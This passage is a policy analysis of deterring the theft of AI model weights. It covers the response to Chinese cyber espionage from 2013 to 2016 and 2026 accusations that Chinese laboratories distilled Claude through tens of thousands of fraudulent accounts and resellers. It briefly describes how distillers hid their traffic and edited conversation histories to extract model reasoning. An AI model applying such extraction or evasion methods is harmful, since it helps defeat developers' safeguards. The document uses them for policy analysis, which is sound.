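In another example, signalling raises the probability of an attack from 26% to 72.9% but still leaves the defender slightly better off, because the defender retaliates mistakenly less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong. Welburn and colleagues call this "anti-deterrence". The result probably doesn't carry over to model weights, because they assume that a correct retaliation recovers 70% to 90% of the harm from an attack. Sanctions would recover almost none of the harm from a stolen model.

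A lineage test is easier to demonstrate than a cyber weapon. A developer can publish its testing method and let outsiders try it on open models, while keeping secret the markers it has planted in its own models. Publishing the method would help thieves evade the test to some extent, but it would also give them a reason to believe the test works. Sanctions don't depend on secrecy either. The United States could therefore show that it had both good tests and painful penalties, and a thief would mainly doubt whether the United States would use them.

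### When retaliation isn't worthwhile

Baliga and colleagues largely set that doubt aside by assuming that *y*, the defender's gain from retaliating, is never negative, so a defender certain of an attacker's guilt has no reason to hold back. They suggest that retaliation might stop an attack in progress, discourage later ones or satisfy a desire for revenge. Once a thief has the weights, the main remaining reason to retaliate is to discourage later thefts.

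Retaliation also harms the defender, for example through lost trade, even when it punishes the right state. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt's *Insight on the Strategy of Cyber Deterrence Through Game Theory* (2019) adds that using a cyber weapon may leave it useless afterwards. If these harms outweigh the benefits, *y* is negative. At *y* = −0.2, for instance, the defender would need to be more than 120% sure of the suspect's guilt, which is impossible, so it would never retaliate. The cutoff would then be zero, and any theft with a positive gain would be worthwhile, however good the lineage tests were.

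A government may have a good idea who was behind an act of espionage and still do little, as American officials did after the OPM breach. The Stimson Center (2025) argues that effective cyber deterrence depends more on political resolve than on technology. Companies can help with technical attribution, but only governments can impose sanctions.

The model also simplifies timing. The defender sees one signal and decides once, but a stolen AI model could surface years after the break-in, or a new test could expose an old release. If governments were still willing to punish the theft by then, the cutoff for releasing a stolen AI model would be higher than 44.5%.

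## What public attribution did to Chinese cyber espionage

Between 2013 and 2015, Americans went from complaining in general terms about Chinese hacking to naming an army unit, charging five of its officers and threatening sanctions. Over roughly the same period, Chinese break-ins at Western companies fell steeply. No other case offers as much evidence on whether naming a state's hackers changes what they do. But China was also reorganising its army and purging corrupt officers at the time, so people still disagree about what caused the decline.

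### A building in Shanghai

The sequence began in 2013, when the American security company Mandiant published *APT1*. The report traced a prolific hacking group to Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army, which worked partly from a twelve-storey building in Shanghai. Mandiant acknowledged one other "unlikely" possibility, that a second, secret organisation was doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

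The group had broken into at least 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006 and taken blueprints, test results, price lists and executives' emails. For the 91 victims whose dates Mandiant knew, the hackers kept their access for an average of 356 days. They took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one victim over ten months. At that rate, they could have copied a two-terabyte file of model weights in about three months.

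Most of the evidence came from the hackers' habits. Mandiant watched them log in to their attack servers 1,905 times over two years, and in 97% of those sessions the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese. Nearly all the internet addresses they used were in China. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) adds that some had used the army's hacking network to reach their personal accounts on Facebook and Twitter, sites that China blocks. The nearest equivalent of a lineage test would have been finding a stolen design inside a Chinese product, and Mandiant did not need to do that.

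McWhorter (2013), in *Mandiant Exposes APT1*, acknowledged that by publishing all this, Mandiant risked losing much of its ability to watch the group. The company released more than 3,000 technical clues so that other companies could search their own networks, and hoped to raise the group's costs at least temporarily.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked details of America's own hacking, just as President Obama was preparing to raise China's hacking with Xi Jinping. FireEye, the security company that had since bought Mandiant, said in its study *Redline Drawn* (2016) that the leaks drew attention away from China and weakened the American position.

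### Five officers and six victims

On May 19, 2014, the United States brought its first criminal charges against known state hackers. The Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* lists 31 counts against five officers of Unit 61398. The victims were five companies and a trade union, each of which was negotiating with Chinese companies, competing with them or involved in a trade dispute with them.

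Prosecutors alleged, for example, that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while the company was building four nuclear power plants in China and discussing technology transfers with a Chinese state-owned company. Another took thousands of files from the solar manufacturer SolarWorld, including its costs and its lawyers' advice, around the time the US Commerce Department found that Chinese rivals were selling solar products below fair value. The unit had also assigned an officer to build a "secret" database about the steel industry for a state-owned company.

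These details made it hard to describe the hacking as ordinary spying. They also took years to become public. Hackers stole emails from the aluminium company Alcoa in June 2008, nearly six years before the charges.

### A threat and a promise

Obama gained a stronger tool in April 2015, when he signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. *Xi's First State Visit to US* (Glaser and Vitello, 2016) describes how his administration used it. In late August, a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington, the Washington Post reported that the White House was drawing up a list of Chinese companies and individuals that had profited from stolen trade secrets. Susan Rice, the national security adviser, apparently warned Beijing that continued theft would spoil the visit, and Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to settle the matter.

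Fortune (2015) reported that the talks ran through the night and that American officials then withheld the sanctions to avoid embarrassing Xi during the visit. Obama therefore got his agreement by threatening sanctions he had not yet used against anyone.

The two presidents announced the deal on September 25. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" aimed at giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime, to set up a hotline and to hold talks twice a year. The deal included no inspections or automatic penalties.

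In the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said the question was whether actions would follow the words, and warned that he could still impose sanctions for past or future hacking. He also said Xi had told him that he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of every one of China's 1.3 billion people, which left Beijing a way to disown hackers whom Washington caught later.

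### What FireEye counted

FireEye's study is the main evidence that Chinese hacking fell. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. It found that they had remotely broken into victims' networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States and 80 were in 25 other countries. FireEye's data came from its own investigations, products and services, so it could easily have missed break-ins at organisations that were not its customers.

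FireEye published its monthly totals as a chart without numbers, so the figures below are other people's readings of it. The first comes from *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, by the cyber policy expert Adam Segal, and the second from MIT Technology Review. The rest are estimates from *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant (Chua, 2017).

| Month | Active compromises | Events |
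|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | 60 | Mandiant names Unit 61398 |
| September 2013 | just over 70 | Peak |
| December 2014 | 35 | Seven months after the charges |
| August 2015 | 15 | News of possible sanctions |
| September 2015 | 10 | Obama and Xi make their agreement |
| May 2016 | 3 | Eight months after the agreement |

FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. On these figures, about nine-tenths of the fall from the peak had already happened by September 2015.

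The monthly figures appear to count every intrusion still under way, including those that had begun earlier. If they counted only new break-ins, four or five months at the 2013 level would have used up the whole total of 262. The distinction matters because the number of active intrusions depends on how long each one lasts:

active intrusions = new break-ins per month × average length in months.

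Some of the decline in active intrusions could reflect better defence rather than any loss of Chinese interest. If hackers break into five networks a month and stay in each for a year, 60 intrusions are active at any time. If victims learn to find and remove them within six months, the number drops to 30, even though the hackers break in as often as before. The 3,000 technical indicators that Mandiant published may have helped companies detect intrusions sooner.

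FireEye may also have undercounted intrusions in the last few months. It published in June 2016 and could include only intrusions that somebody had already discovered. Unit 61398 used to stay in a network for about a year, so some break-ins from early 2016 had probably not been discovered yet. The decline from mid-2014 to mid-2015 is more reliable because investigators had had more time to find intrusions from that period.

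Other evidence suggests the decline was real. MIT Technology Review reports that the heads of the National Security Agency and the CIA also described one. FireEye had no commercial reason to invent it. In August 2016 the company announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, which its executives blamed on the drop in Chinese activity. Its competitor CrowdStrike had reported continuing Chinese intrusions just after the agreement, but according to Chua, CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch later confirmed the decline and called it the biggest success in the field in 30 years.

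Chua argued that the agreement sped up a decline that was already under way. Active compromises fell by 57% between December 2014 and August 2015, from 35 to 15, and by 70% between September 2015 and May 2016, from 10 to 3. But the second percentage is based on very few cases. If FireEye had missed two intrusions in May 2016, the true fall would have been 50%, slower than before the agreement. Chua also found that the monthly figures became steadier afterwards, but this is to be expected because low counts have less room to vary.

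### Why the hacking fell

The decline began the year before the agreement and the threat of sanctions, so neither can have started it, though they may have kept it going. FireEye noticed a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity.

Mandiant's report came early enough to have contributed to the decline in hacking, but the hacking peaked seven months after the report, which is evidence against the idea that exposure alone deters states. FireEye's observations of individual groups also suggest that exposure often changed their methods more than their aims. One group developed replacements for its favourite tool after a report revealed it in late 2014. Another kept attacking chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States without changing its tools. A third apparently stopped targeting American organisations but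 compromised victims in Taiwan, India and Japan, and kept breaking into servers in the United States, presumably to use them in other attacks.

The May 2014 charges fit the timing best, because the decline started within weeks or months of them. They were also the first charges any government had brought against Chinese officers for commercial hacking, though China had faced public accusations before.

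Xi's domestic reforms are harder to date. In January 2013 he promised to crack down on corruption, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new group on internet security. In January 2015 investigators were looking into 16 senior officers, and at the end of that year Xi reorganised the army's cyber forces. Because the reforms were spread over three years, they could seem to explain a decline that began at almost any time in that period.

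Some of the hackers were probably moonlighting. MIT Technology Review points out that, according to the indictment, a state-owned company had "hired" Unit 61398 to build its database, which sounds more like a private business deal than an order from Beijing. A campaign against officers who sold the army's services would have reduced this kind of hacking regardless of what the US did. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told the magazine in 2016 that China was keeping to the agreement because it wanted to modernise the army and reduce corruption, not for the agreement's own sake.

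Comparing regions helps somewhat to separate these explanations. In 2017 John Hultquist, who managed analysis at FireEye, told The Cipher Brief that economic espionage had become rare in the West, with some exceptions in Scandinavia, but continued "unabated" in Asia. A ban on moonlighting should have protected South Korean companies as much as American ones. The difference suggests that foreign pressure had some effect, since most of it came from the West. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because Hultquist also noted that many of the Asian victims made military equipment, and China's army was turning its attention to its neighbours at the time.

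China may also have moved the work to people who were better at hiding it. Mattis (2015), in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace*, set out three possibilities:

- American pressure and Xi's reforms had together pushed the army out of commercial espionage.
- The army had only stopped its soldiers from freelancing, and would still hack companies when its own intelligence needs required it.
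- Beijing had decided that the army was too exposed and had handed commercial espionage to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more skilled.

FireEye's chart would look much the same in all three cases. Mattis thought the causes might well have reinforced one another and would be hard to separate.

Chua doubted that Chinese hackers had become stealthier. In 2016 one well-known group was still using the same remote-access tool and relying on flaws in ageing software such as Adobe Flash. However, investigators could describe only the groups they had detected, so a group that had become much better at hiding would be missing from the evidence.

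Some of the hacking may have shifted to targets in other countries. Segal cites a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky that Chinese attacks on Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

American pressure and Chinese reform may have worked together. The charges gave Beijing a detailed account of what its officers were doing, including work for a state-owned company, perhaps without the leadership's approval. Xi could then stop such work as part of a campaign he already wanted to run. Mattis noted that Washington had made this easier by never accusing China's leaders personally. By the same reasoning, a lineage test that exposed a Chinese company's model as stolen might be most effective when Beijing hadn't approved the theft and could blame the company.

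### The hacking comes back

By 2018 the improvement was fading. In *Is China still stealing Western IP?*, researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute used public reports and interviews with officials and security companies to examine China's agreement with the United States and similar ones with Germany and Australia. They concluded that China was clearly, or likely to be, in breach of all three, according to Segal in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*.

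Segal, who wrote the American part of the study, explained that the Ministry of State Security had taken over much of the responsibility for industrial espionage from the army. The hackers were choosing their targets more carefully and using better techniques. This was close to Mattis's worst case. In The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h*, the institute said the earlier improvement was probably a coincidence, caused by changes inside China that had temporarily reduced commercial hacking.

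*Surge in China theft of Australia company secrets* (Inquirer, 2018) reports that an investigation by two Australian news organisations blamed the ministry for a sharp increase in attacks on Australian companies that year. Geller reports in Politico that, according to experts, hacking of American companies had returned to its previous pace as trade tensions grew after Donald Trump's election in 2016. On that account, China's restraint depended partly on relations with Washington being worth protecting, so a threat to spoil a state visit works only while both governments want the visit.

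Segal warned against judging the attacks by their number rather than their effect on the American economy. His warning applies even more strongly to model weights. A state that cut its active intrusions from 70 to 3 would look far better behaved, but one of the remaining three could be at a leading AI laboratory.

The United States responded mainly with more charges. NPR's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* (2019) counted at least a dozen Chinese individuals and companies charged with hacking offences in 2018 alone. Most defendants charged since 2014 remained in China, out of reach of American courts. By February 2019 the Treasury had not imposed sanctions on China for industrial cyber espionage, although Obama had created the power to do so almost four years earlier.

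In 2020 prosecutors charged Chinese military hackers with stealing personal information on 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers* called the charges "hopelessly anemic" on their own, given the size of the breach. The stolen data was more like the OPM files than like trade secrets, so the charges were another sign that the United States had become less tolerant of ordinary espionage since 2015.

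Two later campaigns had little to do with copying commercial secrets. Volt Typhoon, exposed in 2023, broke into American power, water and transport systems, apparently so that China could disrupt them in a war. Salt Typhoon, exposed in 2024, got into American telephone companies and collected call records and some private conversations. The White House fact sheet on the 2015 agreement contains no promise by either country not to target the other's critical infrastructure in peacetime, although Glaser and Vitello wrote that the two had agreed to this. On this subject, the fact sheet only welcomes a United Nations report on how states should behave online.

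The United States responded by disrupting the hackers' operations and imposing sanctions. In January 2024 the Justice Department announced it had removed Volt Typhoon's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers. A year later the Treasury sanctioned a company in Sichuan over Salt Typhoon. FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes similar measures against a third group, Silk Typhoon. That group had broken into the Treasury's networks through a contractor in late 2024. The Treasury sanctioned one alleged member in January 2025 and another in March, and the Justice Department charged both. Prosecutors said the two men had stolen data from defence companies and sold it.

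Sanctions had become routine by 2025, but they fell on individual hackers and a small contractor. The sanctions list that seemed to worry Beijing in 2015 had included companies that profited from the stolen secrets, and those companies would have had much more to lose.

### What the defenders of indictments say

Lewis has been one of the best-known defenders of charging state hackers. According to Lawfare, he said in November 2015 that the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China, more than we could have hoped for". A year later he gave the credit to Xi's reforms. In 2019 he told NPR that "the Chinese hate the indictments". These statements are compatible if the charges hurt enough to get Beijing's attention and the reforms then had the larger effect, but they show that even supporters of the charges are unsure how much credit the charges deserve.

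*Indictments, Countermeasures, and Deterrence*, a CSIS commentary by Lewis, makes the more modest claim that charges and sanctions can make opponents wary, but that the effect wears off unless governments renew it. The record from 2014 to 2018 is consistent with that, though the United States brought many more charges after 2017 and the hacking still continued.

John Carlin, who led the Justice Department's national security division when it brought the first case, never expected charges to be enough by themselves. FCW's *DOJ official says 'name and shame' is one piece of the puzzle* (2019) reports that he wanted the Trump administration to impose sanctions more often on foreign companies that benefited from state-sponsored theft. That approach would suit stolen model weights fairly well, since a lineage test could help show that a company had benefited.

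Supporters also value the charges for reasons other than deterrence. Hultquist told NPR that the charges give companies information about their attackers that governments used to keep secret. Carlin thought this might lead some companies to reconsider joint ventures in China, so that Beijing would eventually lose business because of the hacking. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) listed other uses, such as disrupting hackers' networks, compensating victims and supporting international norms. It recommended that prosecutors plan carefully how to use each case, because some take years to prepare.

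Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former Justice Department official, told NPR that the embarrassment of a few hackers was very minor compared with secrets worth billions of dollars. He thought charging them might even signal weakness, because so few of the accused ever faced trial. The imbalance would be even greater for a stolen AI model, since a single file might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars and the officer who took it could avoid travelling to the United States.

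FCW also quotes John Demers, Carlin's successor, who argued that refraining from economic espionage must be an international norm, because 90% of the cases his department had charged in eight years involved China. But charges depend on where prosecutors looked and what they could prove, so if they spent most of their effort on China, they would find mostly Chinese cases.

### Which promise would cover stolen weights

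The 2015 agreement did not restrict most espionage, including the kind behind the OPM breach. A FireEye strategist told Politico that the agreement had "definitely worked" but had set only a "narrow norm", which Beijing kept working around.

To fall under the promise, a theft of model weights would have to meet four conditions:

1. A government carried it out or knowingly supported it.
2. The thief used computers to do it, for example by breaking into a server.
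3. The weights were intellectual property, such as a trade secret.
4. The purpose was to give companies a competitive advantage.

Weights that a laboratory keeps on guarded servers would easily meet the third condition. Weights that anyone can download are not secret, so covertly fine-tuning a model like Llama would probably fall outside the agreement, even if it broke the developer's licence. An employee who copied weights onto a drive and walked out with it might not count as a cyber thief. A government could also deny that it had knowingly supported hackers employed by a private contractor.

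The fourth condition would cause the most trouble. FireEye found that hackers often took things with both civilian and military uses, such as navigation technology, and that investigators couldn't classify these thefts without seeing how the thief used the data. Similarly, Mattis noted that breaking into a defence company, even a private one, to learn what American weapons could do was acceptable under Washington's own definition.

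Model weights would be harder to classify than either, because spies and companies can use identical copies. An intelligence service might steal a model for its own analysts and pass it to a company a year later. China could then say the theft was originally for national security.

A lineage test could provide evidence that investigators lacked in 2015. Mandiant could show who had broken into a company, but it is much harder to prove that a Chinese manufacturer used a stolen spreadsheet to price its solar panels. If a Chinese company sold access to a model descended from an American laboratory's secret weights, a test could connect the stolen weights to a commercial product. The test wouldn't prove what the government had intended, but the company's sales would make the commercial benefit hard to deny.

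China may never have accepted the American distinction between espionage for national security and espionage for commercial gain. Security Boulevard's *PRC Stealing Intellectual Property, Despite Agreements?* (2018) quotes the Australian institute's view that hopes of Chinese acceptance "might be wishful thinking". Another article in The Strategist explains that the Chinese concept of national security explicitly includes the economy. In 2012, for example, a Chinese state oil company asked military intelligence for information on American competitors to help it in negotiations. Glaser and Vitello found that some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for agreeing to separate the two kinds of espionage.

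American policy on AI has also made the distinction harder to defend. When Washington requires a licence to give foreigners access to a leading model on national security grounds, it treats the model as a strategic asset as well as a commercial product. China could reply that the United States has always called stealing another country's strategic secrets legitimate espionage.

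## What followed when the United States accused Chinese firms of distillation

In 2026 American companies and officials again accused Chinese organisations of taking technology, named them in public and threatened sanctions, this time over the distillation of AI models. The episode is the nearest thing to a real test of whether detecting copied AI leads to punishment, and whether the copying then stops. By early December, the US government had apparently not sanctioned any of the companies or put them on the Entity List over distillation, and at least one was reportedly still distilling.

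### What Anthropic saw in its accounts

The first detailed accusation came on February 23. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

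Anthropic's evidence came from its own records, including IP addresses and request metadata. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and it matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Account records can identify the culprit, which a lineage test can't do. But Anthropic published totals and a description of its methods, not the records, so outsiders largely had to take its word. It also competes with the laboratories it accused, and it argued in the same post that its findings strengthened the case for export controls on chips, which it supports.

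A larger case followed in June. In *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators about 25,000 fake accounts run by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory, with nearly 29 million exchanges. The campaign ran from April 22 to June 5, according to Uren (2026) in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic called the campaign "brazen" in its letter because it came within weeks of a White House promise to combat distillation. Uren had expected little from that promise because the White House had committed only to sharing information, helping to develop best practices and "exploring" ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

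### The listings that Washington withheld

A few days before the Alibaba case became public, Reuters reported that the US government had yet to impose a long list of penalties (carried by Malay Mail as *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*). A committee of several departments had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department had not published the listings. It had made no additions to the list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

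People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth minerals, which American carmakers and defence companies need. Kessler's bureau did not directly respond to questions about the delay.

The committee had approved listing DeepSeek before Anthropic's February disclosure, so it can't have been responding to that disclosure. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and of trying to obtain American chips through shell companies. The withheld listing therefore suggests that officials were generally reluctant to harm trade relations, even after they had judged a company a security risk and agreed to list it. It doesn't show that Washington was lenient about distillation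 in particular.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had been used to train Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

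Researchers also disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time to distill Fable 5. Anthropic had disabled the model in June because of American export controls, and announced on June 30 that the government had lifted them. That left about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out, plus whatever time Moonshot had before the shutdown. Nobody could train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch in two weeks, but a laboratory can add another model's answers in the last stage of training. MiniMax had needed only a day to redirect its accounts to a new Claude model. The timing limits how much Fable could have contributed, but doesn't rule out the accusation.

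The government published no test of Kimi K3. Anyone could download the weights starting July 27, but comparing weights does not reveal distillation, and similar answers from two models are weak evidence of it.

### The Chinese reply

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month, and China's commerce ministry responded. In CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing and amounted to a double standard. It argued that Washington had ignored the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It promised to take "all measures necessary" if the United States substantially harmed Chinese interests.

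The ministry was right that the White House had shown no evidence about Kimi K3. It also had a fair legal point, since distillation is not illegal and Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate and widely used method. The American companies mainly complain that the Chinese laboratories broke their terms of use. Opening accounts under false identities might be more serious, but no criminal charges appear to have followed.

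CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) led with the ministry's counter-accusation that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry named none of them. The claim is plausible, because American developers openly build on Chinese models, as Cursor did when it based Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But although the practice may be the same on both sides, the permission differs. Moonshot had authorised Cursor's use, and many Chinese developers publish their weights so that others can build on them, while Anthropic forbids people in China to use Claude at all.

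CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that companies in both countries use distillation. These positions are compatible, since distillation can be common without having been used to make a particular model. Chinese officials were somewhat more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments.

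### The September advisory

The September 8 advisory went further than Kratsios had. In it, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai), listed the American models that several of them had used and gave rough dates. The agencies repeated the charge that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. They also judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it had ordered or supported them.

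The agencies do not explain how they knew who did what. Some of their information may come from intelligence and some from companies' account records, but a reader can't tell which is which. They also do not cite tests on the finished Chinese models.

Some of the details are also doubtful. The advisory says that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that September. Both dates fall after the stated period, and both models came too late to help train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. For Moonshot, they list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published under a licence that lets others build on it. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but a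 sceptical foreign ministry could easily use them to dismiss it.

The advisory's three main recommendations were all defensive. They were for American AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share intelligence with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. The agencies did not announce penalties.

Two days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered activity it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), which carried a Reuters story, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of distillation and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. One case involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced class of models. That shows that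 somebody had tried to distil a model of this class, but not that Kimi K3 was trained on the outputs.

Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry again dismissed the US government's accusations as having no basis in fact or law. The Chinese business magazine's headline is about a different charge, made by Anthropic, that Chinese laboratories had passed their own Chinese users' data to Claude during distillation. That charge could embarrass DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot at home more than the copying did, because the people harmed were their customers.

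### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

Reuters produced the evidence that outsiders could check most easily. In November it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, many of which openly described distillation. AsiaOne carried the results in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In a February 2026 paper, researchers including some at the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to generate plans for teams of AI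 agents.

The review found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Government documents encouraged it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not instruct companies to distil American models. The papers are stronger evidence than a total from Anthropic's private logs because the people who did the work wrote them. But they cover a different activity, so a paper describing 10,750 training examples does not confirm that the researchers' employer ran thousands of fake accounts.

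Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official who knew about the Chengdu talks said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### No listing, but a new chip rule

Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* on October 15 that the United States had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation. None appears to have been added for that reason by early December, and no financial sanctions over distillation have come to light.

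Trade talks probably explain much of this. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that within three weeks of the September advisory, the two presidents agreed on a new line of communication about AI while trade talks continued. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no settlement of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. Uren predicted in July that President Trump would not risk the relationship to stop distillation, and so far that has been correct.

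A summit had the opposite effect in 2015, when Obama threatened sanctions just before Xi's visit and Xi sent an official to make a deal. In 2026 the United States also had something to lose if the meetings went badly, including its supply of rare earths. American businesses were divided, and China's commerce ministry cited nearly 200 startups that had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

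Washington did hurt Chinese AI companies in another way on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when a new Commerce Department rule restricting their use of American chips in other countries took effect. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), anyone supplying such chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The restrictions took effect despite the wish for calm, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts them among the strains on the two countries' relations.

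The rule limiting chips is a poor deterrent to distillation, however much it hurts Chinese companies, because it applies to them whether or not they have distilled anything. In the mathematical model of imperfect attribution, an attacker holds back only if attacking makes retaliation more likely. A Chinese laboratory would face the same limit even if it closed all its fake accounts.

### Whether the copying stopped

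A new accusation doesn't necessarily describe new activity, so the dates matter.

| Made public | Accused | When the activity took place | What outsiders could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Before the disclosure | Totals from account records |
| June 24 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Totals from account records |
| July 22 | Moonshot | Before Kimi K3's release | Nothing |
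| September 8 | Six companies | Late 2024 to mid-2026 | Lists of models and dates |
| September 10 | Seven laboratories | December 2025 to August 2026 | Totals from account records |
| November 17 | No formal accusation | Papers from 2024 to 2026 | The researchers' own documents |

Much of the information released in the autumn was old. The advisory dates MiniMax's distillation to late 2025, before Anthropic exposed the company, so it isn't evidence that MiniMax continued afterwards. The papers that Reuters described in most detail also date from February 2026 or earlier.

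Alibaba is the clearest case of activity after the first disclosure. Anthropic had not named it in February, but its campaign in April and May shows that seeing three competitors exposed didn't put it off. There are also signs that it continued after the period in Anthropic's letter. Anthropic's September figure of 151 million exchanges covers May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Even at that peak rate, the 36 days from May 1 to June 5 could account for only

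36 × 3 million = 108 million,

so at least 43 million exchanges must have come later. Some of those probably came after the letter became public on June 24, since Anthropic dates the campaign to July, but the totals don't show how many.

The figures for Moonshot are harder to interpret. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to it in February and more than 23 million in September. The later total may include the earlier one, and some of the increase may be older activity that Anthropic discovered after February. But if the advisory is right about Fable 5, Moonshot continued after February, because Anthropic had not yet released that model then.

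The companies' behaviour had changed by late November, though apparently because distillation had become harder. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October. According to Zhou, one of them stops users from editing a conversation's history, which distillers had been doing to extract the model's reasoning. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on one anonymous source, that such safeguards had slowed Moonshot down and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. The September advisory had already listed several Google models among Moonshot's sources, so this was probably a change of emphasis and not an entirely new practice.

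The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards. The chip rule could delay the model until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* likewise attributes the companies' troubles to both the American government and American AI companies.

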